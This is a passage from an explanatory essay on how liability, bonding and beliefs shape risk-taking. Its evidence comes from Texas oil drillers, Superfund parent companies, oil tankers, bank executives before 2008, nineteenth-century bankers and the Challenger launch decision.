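Nothing similar happened in neighbouring Louisiana. Using Louisiana's producers as a comparison group, Boomhower estimated the effect of the Texas rule at 7.5 percentage points.

The firms that left were worse risks than those that stayed. By the dissertation's estimates, they had committed 42% more environmental violations per well. About 22% of them would have needed more than two years' revenue to plug all their wells, compared with 9.5% of those that stayed.

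Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed produced about 5% less oil and gas once they had bonds. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in the three years before the rule or the three years after. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and many leases changed hands. The smallest three-fifths of firms gave up 12.8% of their most productive leases in the year of the rule, compared with 3.9% in the years around it. Some high-cost production, which may have been doing more harm than good, stopped altogether.

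### Fewer orphan wells and blowouts

Before insurance became compulsory, departing firms left behind about 16 orphan wells a month, and afterwards about 3. The number of orphan wells per lease that departing firms had operated fell by 65%, and by 76% among the smallest 80% of firms. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. That drop came from small producers, since large ones committed about as many violations as before, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

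Blowouts fell by 69%, from about one for every 120 months that a rig spent drilling to about one for every 380. Relative to Louisiana, they fell by 51%.

These environmental results are less certain than the results on exits and production. Accidents are too rare to compare month by month, so Boomhower compared several years before the rule with several years after it, and other things could have changed over that time. He checked every oil and gas rule that Texas introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002 and found the others were mostly procedural.

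The fall in blowouts is surprisingly large, because a $25,000 bond can't have added much to what a driller stood to lose from a blowout that costs millions. The departure of careless firms explains only a little of the fall, since the dissertation found that blowouts fell 62% among firms that stayed and 67% overall. Insurers may have pressed their clients to be more careful in general, but some of the improvement may have had another cause.

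### What the drillers believed

Small producers clearly responded to a change in who would pay. But, as with the dam owners, a high premium would also have swayed a driller who thought a blowout could never happen to him, and Boomhower had no data on what drillers believed.

Orphan wells are the best evidence that false beliefs were not the main problem. A driller can know that an empty well needs plugging without estimating a probability, so those who abandoned their wells were probably avoiding a bill they could foresee. The evidence on blowouts is less clear. The largest firms, which had the most to lose, changed least. This fits the theory, but owners of very small firms may also have been more optimistic or less skilled than managers of large ones.

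### A court ruling that protected parent companies

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied a Supreme Court decision that made some companies less likely to pay for pollution, with no insurer involved.

Under the US Superfund law, the government can make those responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up, which costs $43 million on average. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company must pay if its subsidiary can't. In some states, courts held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have controlled it. In others, courts protected parents except in cases such as fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, giving parents in the first group of states protection that parents in the second already had.

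Each group contained about half the plants in the study. Akey and Appel compared plants that had the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so a parent's financial troubles or a national decline in one chemical can't explain the results. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic emissions into the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. They also became 15–17% less likely to change their equipment or processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from plants taking fewer precautions.

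The increase came mostly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's formula predicts. Protecting a parent makes no difference if its subsidiary can pay for its own clean-up. Investors seem to have understood the ruling's value, since shares in the parents with the most at stake rose by about 1% around the oral arguments.

The ruling provided no new information about how dangerous the chemicals were, so a change in beliefs about the danger is an unlikely explanation. The study is good evidence that firms take less care when someone else will pay, but most of this pollution was routine waste disposal, so it can't show whether the effect is larger for rare disasters.

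### Why oil companies kept their tankers

If firms respond to liability so readily, a large company might escape it by hiring a small one to do the dangerous work. Many people expected this after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. In 1990, Congress raised the federal limits on liability and let states set their own rules. Of the 23 coastal states, 20 chose unlimited liability. Tanker owners warned that single-ship companies with few assets would replace responsible carriers.

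Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found the opposite. About twenty major oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and about 67% from 1992 onwards. The amount they carried rose from 52 million tons in 1989 to 110 million in 1990, although total shipments fell.

Brooks explains this with a numerical example. A large firm can do a job itself or hire a contractor that has only 500. An accident would do 1,000 of damage. High care costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance of an accident, while low care costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance. The job is worth 100 if it goes well and nothing after an accident. If the large firm does the job, it takes high care and expects a profit of 79 (99 − 10 − 10). The contractor would take low care and could pay only half the damage, so the two firms together expect 86 (98 − 2 − 10). Hiring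 the contractor is more profitable, but the victims of an accident bear the half of the damage it can't pay.

Suppose there is a probability *q* that the large firm has to pay whatever the contractor can't. The joint profit from hiring him falls to 86 − 10*q*, so the large firm is better off doing the job itself if *q* is above 70%. If the damage doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to about 57%. So higher liability can make contracting out less attractive if the large firm has a good chance of being held responsible anyway. Some states had made the owners of the oil liable as well as the owners of the ship, and a spill could ruin an oil company's reputation even if another company was carrying the oil.

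Congress passed the law only in August 1990, yet the majors' share had already jumped that year, which is a little puzzling. Brooks confirmed the jump with a separate list of the largest carriers. Several oil companies moved their tankers into subsidiaries with unrelated names, and a few sold their fleets, so they were not simply embracing responsibility.

Companies in other industries have also used small firms to escape liability. Brooks cites an estimate by Ringleb and Wiggins that the desire to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20%. Ringleb and Wiggins studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which may take decades to cause disease. By then a small contractor may no longer exist, and the harm may be hard to trace to the company that hired it, whereas an oil spill is obvious immediately.

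Large firms can also avoid plugging old oil wells by selling them, since a company is usually no longer responsible for plugging a well it has sold (Macey, Baer and Drall, *Too Liable To Regulate*). Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that those earning little were especially likely to be sold, often to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, the new owners of non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have plugged them than owners of similar unsold wells. Some firms may have sold because small firms can sometimes run an old well more cheaply, but the wells that were sold produced about as much afterwards as those that were not.

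### Bonds that are too small

A bond makes a firm pay for harm only up to the bond's value. If a driller with assets *A* has a yearly chance *p* of causing damage *L*, a bond of *B*, priced according to the risk, raises its expected yearly cost from *p* × min(*L*, *A*) to roughly *p* × min(*L*, *A* + *B*). For the driller with $1 million and a 1% chance of a $10 million accident, a $25,000 bond raises that cost from $10,000 to $10,250, while the expected damage is $100,000 a year.

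The Texas bonds were not enough to pay even for plugging. Wells in the state averaged 3,300 feet deep, and the regulator estimated that plugging cost $2 per foot, so plugging 99 wells would cost about $650,000, while the bond for that many wells was $50,000. The rule probably worked as well as it did because an insurer who expects to lose even $50,000 will charge a weak firm a high price or refuse to cover it.

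Other states have had the same problem. Ho and Munnings, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of the 13 states they studied. On federal land, a company can cover all its wells in a state with a bond of as little as $500,000 (Taxpayers for Common Sense, *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*, 2026). That would pay to clean up seven wells at the average cost of $71,000 (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2025). Small producers in Wyoming still welcomed a delay in raising federal bonds to the new minimums (Cowboy State Daily, *Wyoming Oil And Gas Operators Cheer Delay Of Biden-Era 1,400% Bond Rate Hike*, 2025). Taxpayers pay for much of the shortfall. Congress set aside $4.7 billion for orphan wells in a recent infrastructure law.

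Larger bonds can also drive out firms that do more good than harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the best requirement may therefore be lower than the full harm. In Texas, one newspaper warned that the rule could close thousands of honest family businesses, while another ran the headline "Can't Afford the Bond? Then Don't Run a Well."

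The effect of compulsory insurance also depends on whether insurers can tell how careful their clients are. Shavell imagines someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage. Uninsured, he gains $100 by reducing that chance to 0.9%. If he has $500,000 of cover and the insurer lowers his premium to match, he gains $500. But if the insurer can't tell whether he has taken more care, his premium stays the same, and he may take less care than he would without insurance. Insurers in Texas could look at the number and depth of a producer's wells and its record of violations. Insurers of a new technology have much less to go on, which is a problem for proposals to require AI developers to buy insurance.

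### Firms that regulators are afraid to bankrupt

A firm's clean-up bill can grow so large that regulators stop trying to make the firm pay, because enforcing the law would bankrupt it and leave the state with its abandoned wells or mines. Macey and colleagues (2026) call such firms "too liable to regulate".

Macey and colleagues' main example is Diversified Energy, which owned about 68,000 oil and gas wells, more than the next five producers combined. Many of these wells hardly produce anything, and Macey and colleagues estimate that plugging them all would cost $3.3–3.8 billion. The company's 2023 revenue was $1.05 billion. Roughly a quarter of its wells came from major producers, including Chevron. In 2021 Pennsylvania agreed to let Diversified plug just fifty wells a year there. At that rate, it would need about 740 years to finish.

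Insurers can also be judgment-proof. As the coal industry declined, stronger insurers stopped selling bonds for cleaning up mines, and Indemnity National took over much of the business. It now backs about 70% of such bonds in West Virginia. In 2020, one of its large clients laid off its workforce. State officials decided not to claim on the client's bonds because they thought doing so would probably bankrupt the insurer.

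In West Virginia, officials concluded that enforcement would probably cause a collapse. Diversified's case is less certain, because Macey and colleagues infer the regulators' motive from how little they did, and regulators can be lenient for other reasons, such as political pressure or too few staff. Still, a firm in this position has an incentive to keep nearly empty wells in production, because it has to plug them once it admits they are finished.

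Macey and colleagues recommend bonds that cover the full cost of clean-up, with the money set aside in advance. This would remove the regulator's dilemma, because the state could pay for the work even if the firm failed. It would come too late for many existing wells, though. A company that can't afford to plug its wells can't afford a full bond for them either, so the state has to collect the money before drilling starts, or at least while the well still earns enough to cover the bond.

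## Banks, their shareholders and the crash of 2008

Banks, like small oil drillers, can do far more damage than they can pay for. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined 98 large American banks and found that at the end of 2006 shareholders' money funded, on average, only 6.7% of a bank's assets. Depositors and other lenders had supplied nearly all the rest. If the assets of such a bank lost a tenth of their value, shareholders would lose everything and someone else would bear the remaining loss.

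A hypothetical bank has $5 million from shareholders and $95 million from depositors. It can make an investment that has a 90% chance of earning $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $50 million. On average the investment loses $4.1 million. But the shareholders can lose only their $5 million, so on average they gain $400,000 (0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $5 million).

Before 2008 many American banks bet on house prices. Prices in twenty metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, according to *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014). Lenders gave mortgages to subprime borrowers, people with poor credit records. Investment banks bundled thousands of these mortgages into securities, which entitled their buyers to the borrowers' payments. House prices then fell by more than 30%, and many borrowers defaulted. In 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns sold itself in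 an emergency and its rival Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The federal government's rescue program gave money to 54 of the 98 banks.

Bankers may have known the danger and left creditors and taxpayers to bear the losses, or they may not have believed in it. Bankers who knew a crash was coming would likely have avoided buying houses, sold their own banks' shares and passed the mortgage securities on to outsiders, while those who did not believe in the danger would likely have bought houses as readily as anyone and kept their shares and many of the securities. Making bankers pay more of the losses should make them more careful if they know the danger, but should change little if they think it doesn't exist.

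These tests can't easily identify a banker who thought a crash was unlikely but possible, and took the gamble because creditors would bear most of the loss. She might also have bought a house and kept her shares.

### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

A banker's decisions about her own home are a good guide to her beliefs about house prices, because she loses her own money if the home's price falls. Cheng and colleagues picked 400 people from the attendance list of the securitization industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were middle managers who traded or priced mortgage securities. The researchers used public records to trace the homes these people owned between 2000 and 2010, along with those of two comparison groups: 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

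| | Mortgage managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Extra or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Return compared with never trading, 2000–2010 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The mortgage managers did not sell early, and they bought more than the others as prices neared their peak. After adjustment for age and other differences, their purchases and returns differed significantly from the analysts' but not from the lawyers'. The gap in purchases between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York.

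Buying and selling homes cost managers at firms that issued mortgage securities about 6 percentage points more than it cost managers at firms that invested in them, even though the issuers' managers might have been expected to know most about the loans inside the securities.

Large bonuses might explain the purchases. Managers who bought homes during the boom had incomes 37% higher, on average, than those who had bought before it. For analysts, the difference was 16%. But managers who expected a crash in their own industry should have known that the bonuses would not last, and bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes. They did not clearly do so. In 2007 and 2008 they also sold an unusually large number of the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to continue.

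Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether managers had bet against housing in some other way. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so they might have been confident about housing in their own neighbourhoods while doubting the loans they were packaging.

The study by Cheng and colleagues is strong evidence that the managers did not see a crash coming, but weaker evidence about how seriously they took a small chance of one. If house prices have a 90% chance of rising 8% and a 10% chance of falling 30%, the average outcome is a 4.2% rise, so a manager who knew those odds could sensibly buy a second home. But if the 10% worried her, she might borrow as much as possible, or buy in a state where lenders can't easily pursue a defaulter's other assets. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that managers did either more than analysts did.

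### The odds that analysts gave a crash

Analysts at Lehman quantified that small chance in August 2005. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reproduces their forecast for a pool of new subprime mortgages.

| House prices | Probability | Loss on the mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
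| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Lehman's analysts called the last scenario a "meltdown". Weighted by probability, the five losses average 6.0%, close to the 5.6% in the central scenario. Someone who ignored the meltdown would have reached nearly the same figure.

The analysts were good at predicting how losses would depend on house prices, and their main mistake was about the prices themselves. By 2012, the forecast loss on similar mortgages was about 22%, after prices had fallen by much more than the 14% in the meltdown scenario.

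The crash alone doesn't prove that Lehman's 5% estimate was too low, because events with a 5% chance do happen. But the historical record gave little support for the forecast. After inflation, American house prices had risen by less than 1% a year between 1890 and 2004, yet Lehman's analysts thought growth of at least 8% a year was more likely than flat or falling prices. Analysts at JPMorgan were slow to change their minds even after prices began to drop. In September 2007 they titled a report "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation). Their next report, six weeks later, began with the word "UGLY!"

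A bank's published research may not reflect what its staff believed, since banks that sell mortgage securities have a motive to reassure their customers. But many banks also kept large amounts of these securities. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Six of the ten institutions with the largest losses owned companies that made subprime loans. The biggest winner was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no experience of mortgages, who made $15 billion by betting that the loans would fail.

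Much of the damage came from the way banks had divided the losses. They sold each mortgage security in slices, and the lower-rated slices absorbed losses first. If those slices made up 20% of the security, and lenders recovered half of each defaulted loan, 40% of borrowers could default before the top slice lost anything. This protection mostly worked, and investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the top-rated slices created in 2006.

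But banks also bundled 90 to 100 of the lower-rated slices into new securities, called collateralized debt obligations, and divided these into slices too. Rating agencies gave the top slices their highest grade, AAA. The new securities would have been safe if the underlying slices had failed only a few at a time. A nationwide fall in house prices made many of them fail together, so even investors in the AAA slices suffered heavy losses.

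Foote and colleagues conclude that distorted beliefs, rather than distorted incentives, caused the crisis. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) presents the opposite view, that financial firms used investors' lack of information about privately issued mortgage securities for short-term gain. Foote and colleagues reply that issuers gave investors detailed data on the loans, and even labelled those made without checking the borrower's income.

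However, Cheng and colleagues cite many studies in which lenders who planned to sell their loans checked borrowers less carefully. This is compatible with sincere optimism, because a lender who expects rising house prices to cover any default has little reason to check incomes, and even less if he is about to sell the loan.

### What executives lost and what they had already taken

A bank can lose heavily on a gamble that made its executives rich, so we can't tell from the banks' losses what their executives stood to gain. Fahlenbrach and Stulz therefore calculated how many dollars each bank's chief executive would personally gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. If the problem was that executives had too little at stake, banks whose chief executives had more at stake should have done better in the crisis.

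Banks did worse when their chief executives held larger stakes in them. When the stake was one standard deviation larger, the bank's share return over 2007 and 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower, and its return on equity in 2008 was 10.5 points lower. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or gave their chief executives stronger incentives through stock options did not do significantly worse than others.

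Chief executives generally did not sell their shares before the crash either. They held an average of $61.5 million in their banks' shares at the end of 2006 and lost an average of $31.5 million. The median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reported trades that would have protected the others from a fall in the share price.

This is good evidence that chief executives did not expect the crash, and it counts against the idea that they knowingly sacrificed their shareholders. It is weaker evidence about harm to everyone else, because shareholders may want a bank to gamble. The shareholders of the imaginary bank with $5 million would profit on average from its bad investment, and a chief executive who owned many shares would have the same reason to make it. Another possible explanation for the poor results is that optimistic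 chief executives kept more shares and took more risk.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that executives' losses in 2008 have to be set against what they had already been paid. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak. But between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and sales of shares and options, and the top five at Lehman received about $1 billion. The two teams' holdings had been worth about $800 million and $600 million at the start of 2000, so both teams came out well ahead. Neither firm recovered any of the bonuses after it collapsed.

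Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the crash, because otherwise they would have sold everything. They argue that pay based on short-term results rewarded executives for raising profits now at the risk of a large loss at some unknown date. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call this the managerial incentives hypothesis.

An executive could respond to such an incentive while judging the risk correctly. Suppose a strategy adds $10 million to his pay in each good year but has a 10% annual chance of destroying $50 million of his shares. In the first year he expects to gain $9 million and lose $5 million, so the gamble is worth taking for him. If the crash comes, he will still hold the shares and lose the $50 million, just as an executive who had never considered the risk would.

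Bebchuk and colleagues show that executives could have had this motive to gamble, but they don't show that it affected anyone's decisions. They studied ten executives at two banks chosen because they failed, and executives at safer banks may have cashed out just as much. Still, their figures undermine the argument that executives who lost so much can't have had a reason to gamble.

### Bankers who married at the right time

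Changes in the law offer a cleaner test of incentives, as they did with the Texas drillers. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when a manager could lose personal wealth if his bank failed. Under the old marriage laws, a husband generally took control of his wife's property, so his creditors could seize it. New laws protected a wife's property, but only if the couple married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on when they had married.

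Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more for each dollar of capital. They were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878.

Managers who married after the laws changed were probably younger, which might explain some of their recklessness. But youth doesn't easily explain why Koudijs and colleagues found the strongest effect among bankers whose wives came from relatively wealthy families, the men whom the new laws protected most.

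Greater liability could do harm if it made bankers too timid to finance useful projects. To check this, Koudijs and colleagues looked at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census. Steam power required a large upfront investment, and firms were more likely to use it in counties with more bank capital. It made no difference whether the presidents of those banks had married before or after the change in the law. The extra risks taken by the protected bankers do not seem to have brought their counties more investment of this kind.

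The marriage laws, like the Supreme Court ruling on parent companies, changed who would pay without changing what anyone knew about the danger. The study is therefore good evidence that personal liability can restrain bankers. But depressions were a familiar danger in the nineteenth century, and liability may restrain bankers much less when they do not believe in the danger.

Many American bank shareholders also faced double liability until the 1930s. If their bank failed, they lost their shares and could owe up to the shares' face value. For the imaginary bank, double liability could raise the shareholders' possible loss from $5 million to $10 million. They would then expect to lose $100,000 on the bad investment, so they would turn it down.

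The economist Richard Grossman (2001) compared American states with different liability rules and found that double liability was associated with safer banks in calm periods but not during widespread financial distress. Felipe Aldunate and colleagues, however, later compared banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression, and found that those whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability got into distress roughly 30% more often than those whose shareholders could owe more. Comparing neighbours is the more convincing method, because states far apart differ in many ways besides their banking laws.

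### A crisis without cynics

Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012), in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, explain how a crisis like the one in 2008 could happen even if nobody tried to exploit anyone. They assume that investors want securities that pay a safe, steady income, and that they overlook certain unlikely risks. The banks that create the securities may overlook the same risks.

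Suppose a new security pays $100 unless house prices fall nationwide, in which case it pays $40. If the chance of such a fall is 5%, the security pays $97 on average. An investor who overlooks this possibility thinks the security will certainly pay $100 and values it as highly as a safe government bond. Banks will therefore create and sell far more of these securities than they could if investors saw the risk.

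When investors notice the risk of a crash, they try to exchange the security for government bonds, because they had wanted something safe. Few others want to buy it, so its price may fall well below $97, even though the chance of a crash was 5% all along. Gennaioli and colleagues argue that markets would be fragile even if nobody had borrowed to invest, because the problem is the large quantity of securities that people wrongly thought were safe. Rules that only limit banks' borrowing would not remove that problem.

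*Neglected Risks*, a later paper by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, suggests why people overlook such risks. In its model, a run of good news makes investors too confident that times are good. A little bad news doesn't change their minds, because the news as a whole still suggests good times, but enough of it changes their beliefs suddenly and causes a crisis. JPMorgan's reports from 2007 fit this pattern well.

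The theory also fits the AAA slices of collateralized debt obligations, which were safe except in a nationwide fall in house prices. It fits Lehman's forecast less well, because the analysts had described the meltdown, estimated the losses and given it a probability of 5%. Investors who read the forecast may have underestimated the chance of a meltdown, or accepted the 5% and then ignored it, and their purchases don't show which.

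### When belief and incentive work together

The home purchases and the forecasts make it hard to maintain that most people in the mortgage business knew a crash was coming. The evidence from marriage laws and double liability shows that bankers take more risk when they have less to lose, but not how much of the crash of 2008 this explains. The shares that executives kept suggest that they did not expect a crash, though the money they had already taken could have given them a reason to gamble anyway.

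Incentives can also shape beliefs, which may be why managers at the firms that issued mortgage securities did particularly badly with their own homes. Cheng and colleagues can't tell whether the managers' jobs made them optimistic, but warn that changing how bankers are paid may not be enough to prevent another crisis.

Optimism and limited liability can each lead a bank's owners to ignore part of the same loss. Suppose a bank with $5 million of shareholders' money is thinking of buying $100 million of subprime mortgages. By Lehman's estimate, the bank would lose $17.1 million on them in a meltdown. Lehman's analysts put the chance of a meltdown at 5%, but suppose it was really 20%. The table shows how much the bank's owners would expect to lose from a meltdown.

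| | Owners think the chance is 5% | Owners know the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can lose only their $5 million | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Owners must pay the whole loss | $855,000 | $3.42 million |

Suppose the mortgages earned $1.5 million more than a safe investment whenever the loss did not occur, an average gain of at least $1.2 million before counting the loss. Only owners who knew the true odds and had to pay the whole loss would refuse them. Correcting the owners' beliefs without changing their liability would not stop the purchase, nor would making them fully liable while they still believed the chance of the loss was 5%.

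## The space shuttle Challenger and the lesson of near misses

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. Rubber seals in a joint of one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters had failed in the cold, letting hot gas leak through. Few of the mortgage bankers who misjudged the risk of a crash in 2005 had ever seen one of that kind, but engineers at NASA and its contractors had been finding damaged seals for more than four years before the Challenger accident.

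### 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, compares estimates from within NASA of the odds of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put the odds at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put them at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

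The engineers disagreed among themselves. Those at the main engines' manufacturer estimated the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's management said 1 in 100,000, the same figure it gave for the whole shuttle, which implied that the other parts added almost no risk.

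The best historical evidence was about the boosters. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman, a physicist, thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for a mature design, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that success was almost certain or that it ought to be.

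NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68, before it retired the fleet in 2011. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been.

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis, used thirty years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the shuttle had been at each stage. According to a press report reproduced by collectSPACE, the risk of losing the shuttle was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, ending with Challenger's final flight. At those odds, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 earlier flights without a loss. These estimates rely on a model and a good deal of hindsight, but the shuttle's perfect record in 1985 could not have refuted them. As in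 the gambling experiments, the sample was too small. By the same 5% standard that gave the upper bound for the dam, 24 safe flights rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

### How damaged seals became acceptable

Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, one as a backup for the other. The design did not allow for hot gas to erode either ring. When erosion occurred, NASA came to accept it in several steps.

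- In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring.
- In December 1982, NASA stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, so a single failure could now destroy the shuttle. A few months later it waived its rule that such a part must have a backup.
- In 1984, as more rings came back eroded, engineers calculated how much erosion a ring could survive, and treated anything less as an acceptable risk.
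- In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that soot had blown past the first ring in two joints. The flights continued.
- That summer, they discovered that a seal in a booster's nozzle had failed completely on an April flight. NASA formally blocked further launches, then waived the block for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

Officials defended these decisions in engineering terms. In one case, the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin for the unexpected, added to a design that already works. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

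NASA also had a formula for predicting the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to past damage. Some measurements were twice what the curve predicted and others were half, so the next flight could easily have twice the predicted erosion.

NASA also loosened its standards for the main engines. Originally, it would certify an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice that long without failing. Then turbine blades began to crack, in one case by 1,375 seconds of running at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. The last inspection to find no cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, so the original rule would have allowed only 550. Defenders of the new limit pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

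### The night before the launch

On 27 January, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA managers. The engineers recommended against launching unless the seals were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature of the January 1985 flight. NASA's managers challenged the evidence that cold was the cause of seal damage, because seals had also been damaged at 75°F. One manager said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

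Thiokol asked for a break. In private, its senior managers overruled the engineers, after one of the managers told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended a launch. Nobody told the officials with the final say that there had been a dispute.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that a contractor normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night he and his colleagues had to prove that it was not. When a failure is rare and poorly understood, neither side can usually prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

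The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. They had concentrated on flights with damaged seals and left out the undamaged ones. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven of those had damage to the joints between segments. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was 35/8,855, or about 1 in 250. But the engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts, and it is easier to see which flights to include in hindsight.

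### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had gone through a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a departure from what they expected and then use it as the standard for judging the next one. She had expected to find instead that they broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

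Vaughan's evidence is that managers and engineers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. The waivers were official and on record. Until the eve of the launch, the engineers who knew the seals best had gone along with flying. Managers had often delayed launches for safety, and they knew that losing a shuttle would hurt the agency far more than delaying a launch by a day. When Thiokol's engineers proposed a limit of 53°F, it contradicted their earlier judgments, and the managers demanded the kind of data they always demanded. If Vaughan is right, the managers underestimated the risk, and the whole organisation produced that error through its normal paperwork.

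The presidential commission put more weight on outside pressure. NASA was trying to work up to 24 flights a year, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Feynman thought that NASA's engineers could not keep up with the schedule under the original safety rules, and that people therefore altered the rules, "often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights could go ahead on time. He suggested that managers may have given the figure of 1 in 100,000 to impress the government, which paid for the shuttle, or may have sincerely believed it because they hardly communicated with their engineers.

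The people who decided to launch stayed on the ground, and nobody had told the crew about the trouble with the seals. The risk was therefore an externality, borne by a crew who could not weigh it for themselves. Astronauts accept danger, as test pilots do, but the presence of McAuliffe, a teacher, implied that the shuttle was safe enough for ordinary citizens.

Feynman's study of the shuttle's computer software suggests that staying on the ground does not fully explain why standards loosened. The programmers did not fly either, and they worked for the same agency on the same schedule. But a separate group tested their code as a suspicious customer would, and treated every error as very serious, even though no flight was at stake in the tests. Feynman found no gradual lowering of standards in the software work, although managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests to save money. Correcting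 a line of code was also cheaper than grounding the fleet and redesigning a booster, so the comparison does not rule out schedule pressure as a cause.

Vaughan persuades me that nobody thought, "this will probably kill them, but we are late", but I find her argument less persuasive as a reply to Feynman. A manager under pressure to launch has a reason to accept a reassuring calculation without checking it, and he can do that sincerely for years. Vaughan herself says the pressure to keep flying played a large part in what came to seem normal.

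### Promoting a lucky manager

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Each flight that returned with eroded seals was a near miss, as were the many flights on which insulating foam broke off and hit the shuttle. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing seven more astronauts.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people respond to near misses. Participants, who included NASA managers and contractors as well as students, read about a project manager who had made questionable decisions while preparing an unmanned spacecraft. The decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or survived only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission simply succeeded,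 and higher than the one whose mission failed. According to the summary in *Management Insights* (2008), they also thought the lucky manager deserved promotion more than the one whose mission failed.

Suppose 100 managers each take a shortcut that has a 10% chance of ruining their mission. About 90 of them will get away with it, and an organisation that judges by results will promote from those 90. After a few rounds of promotion, many of its senior staff will have taken shortcuts that worked.

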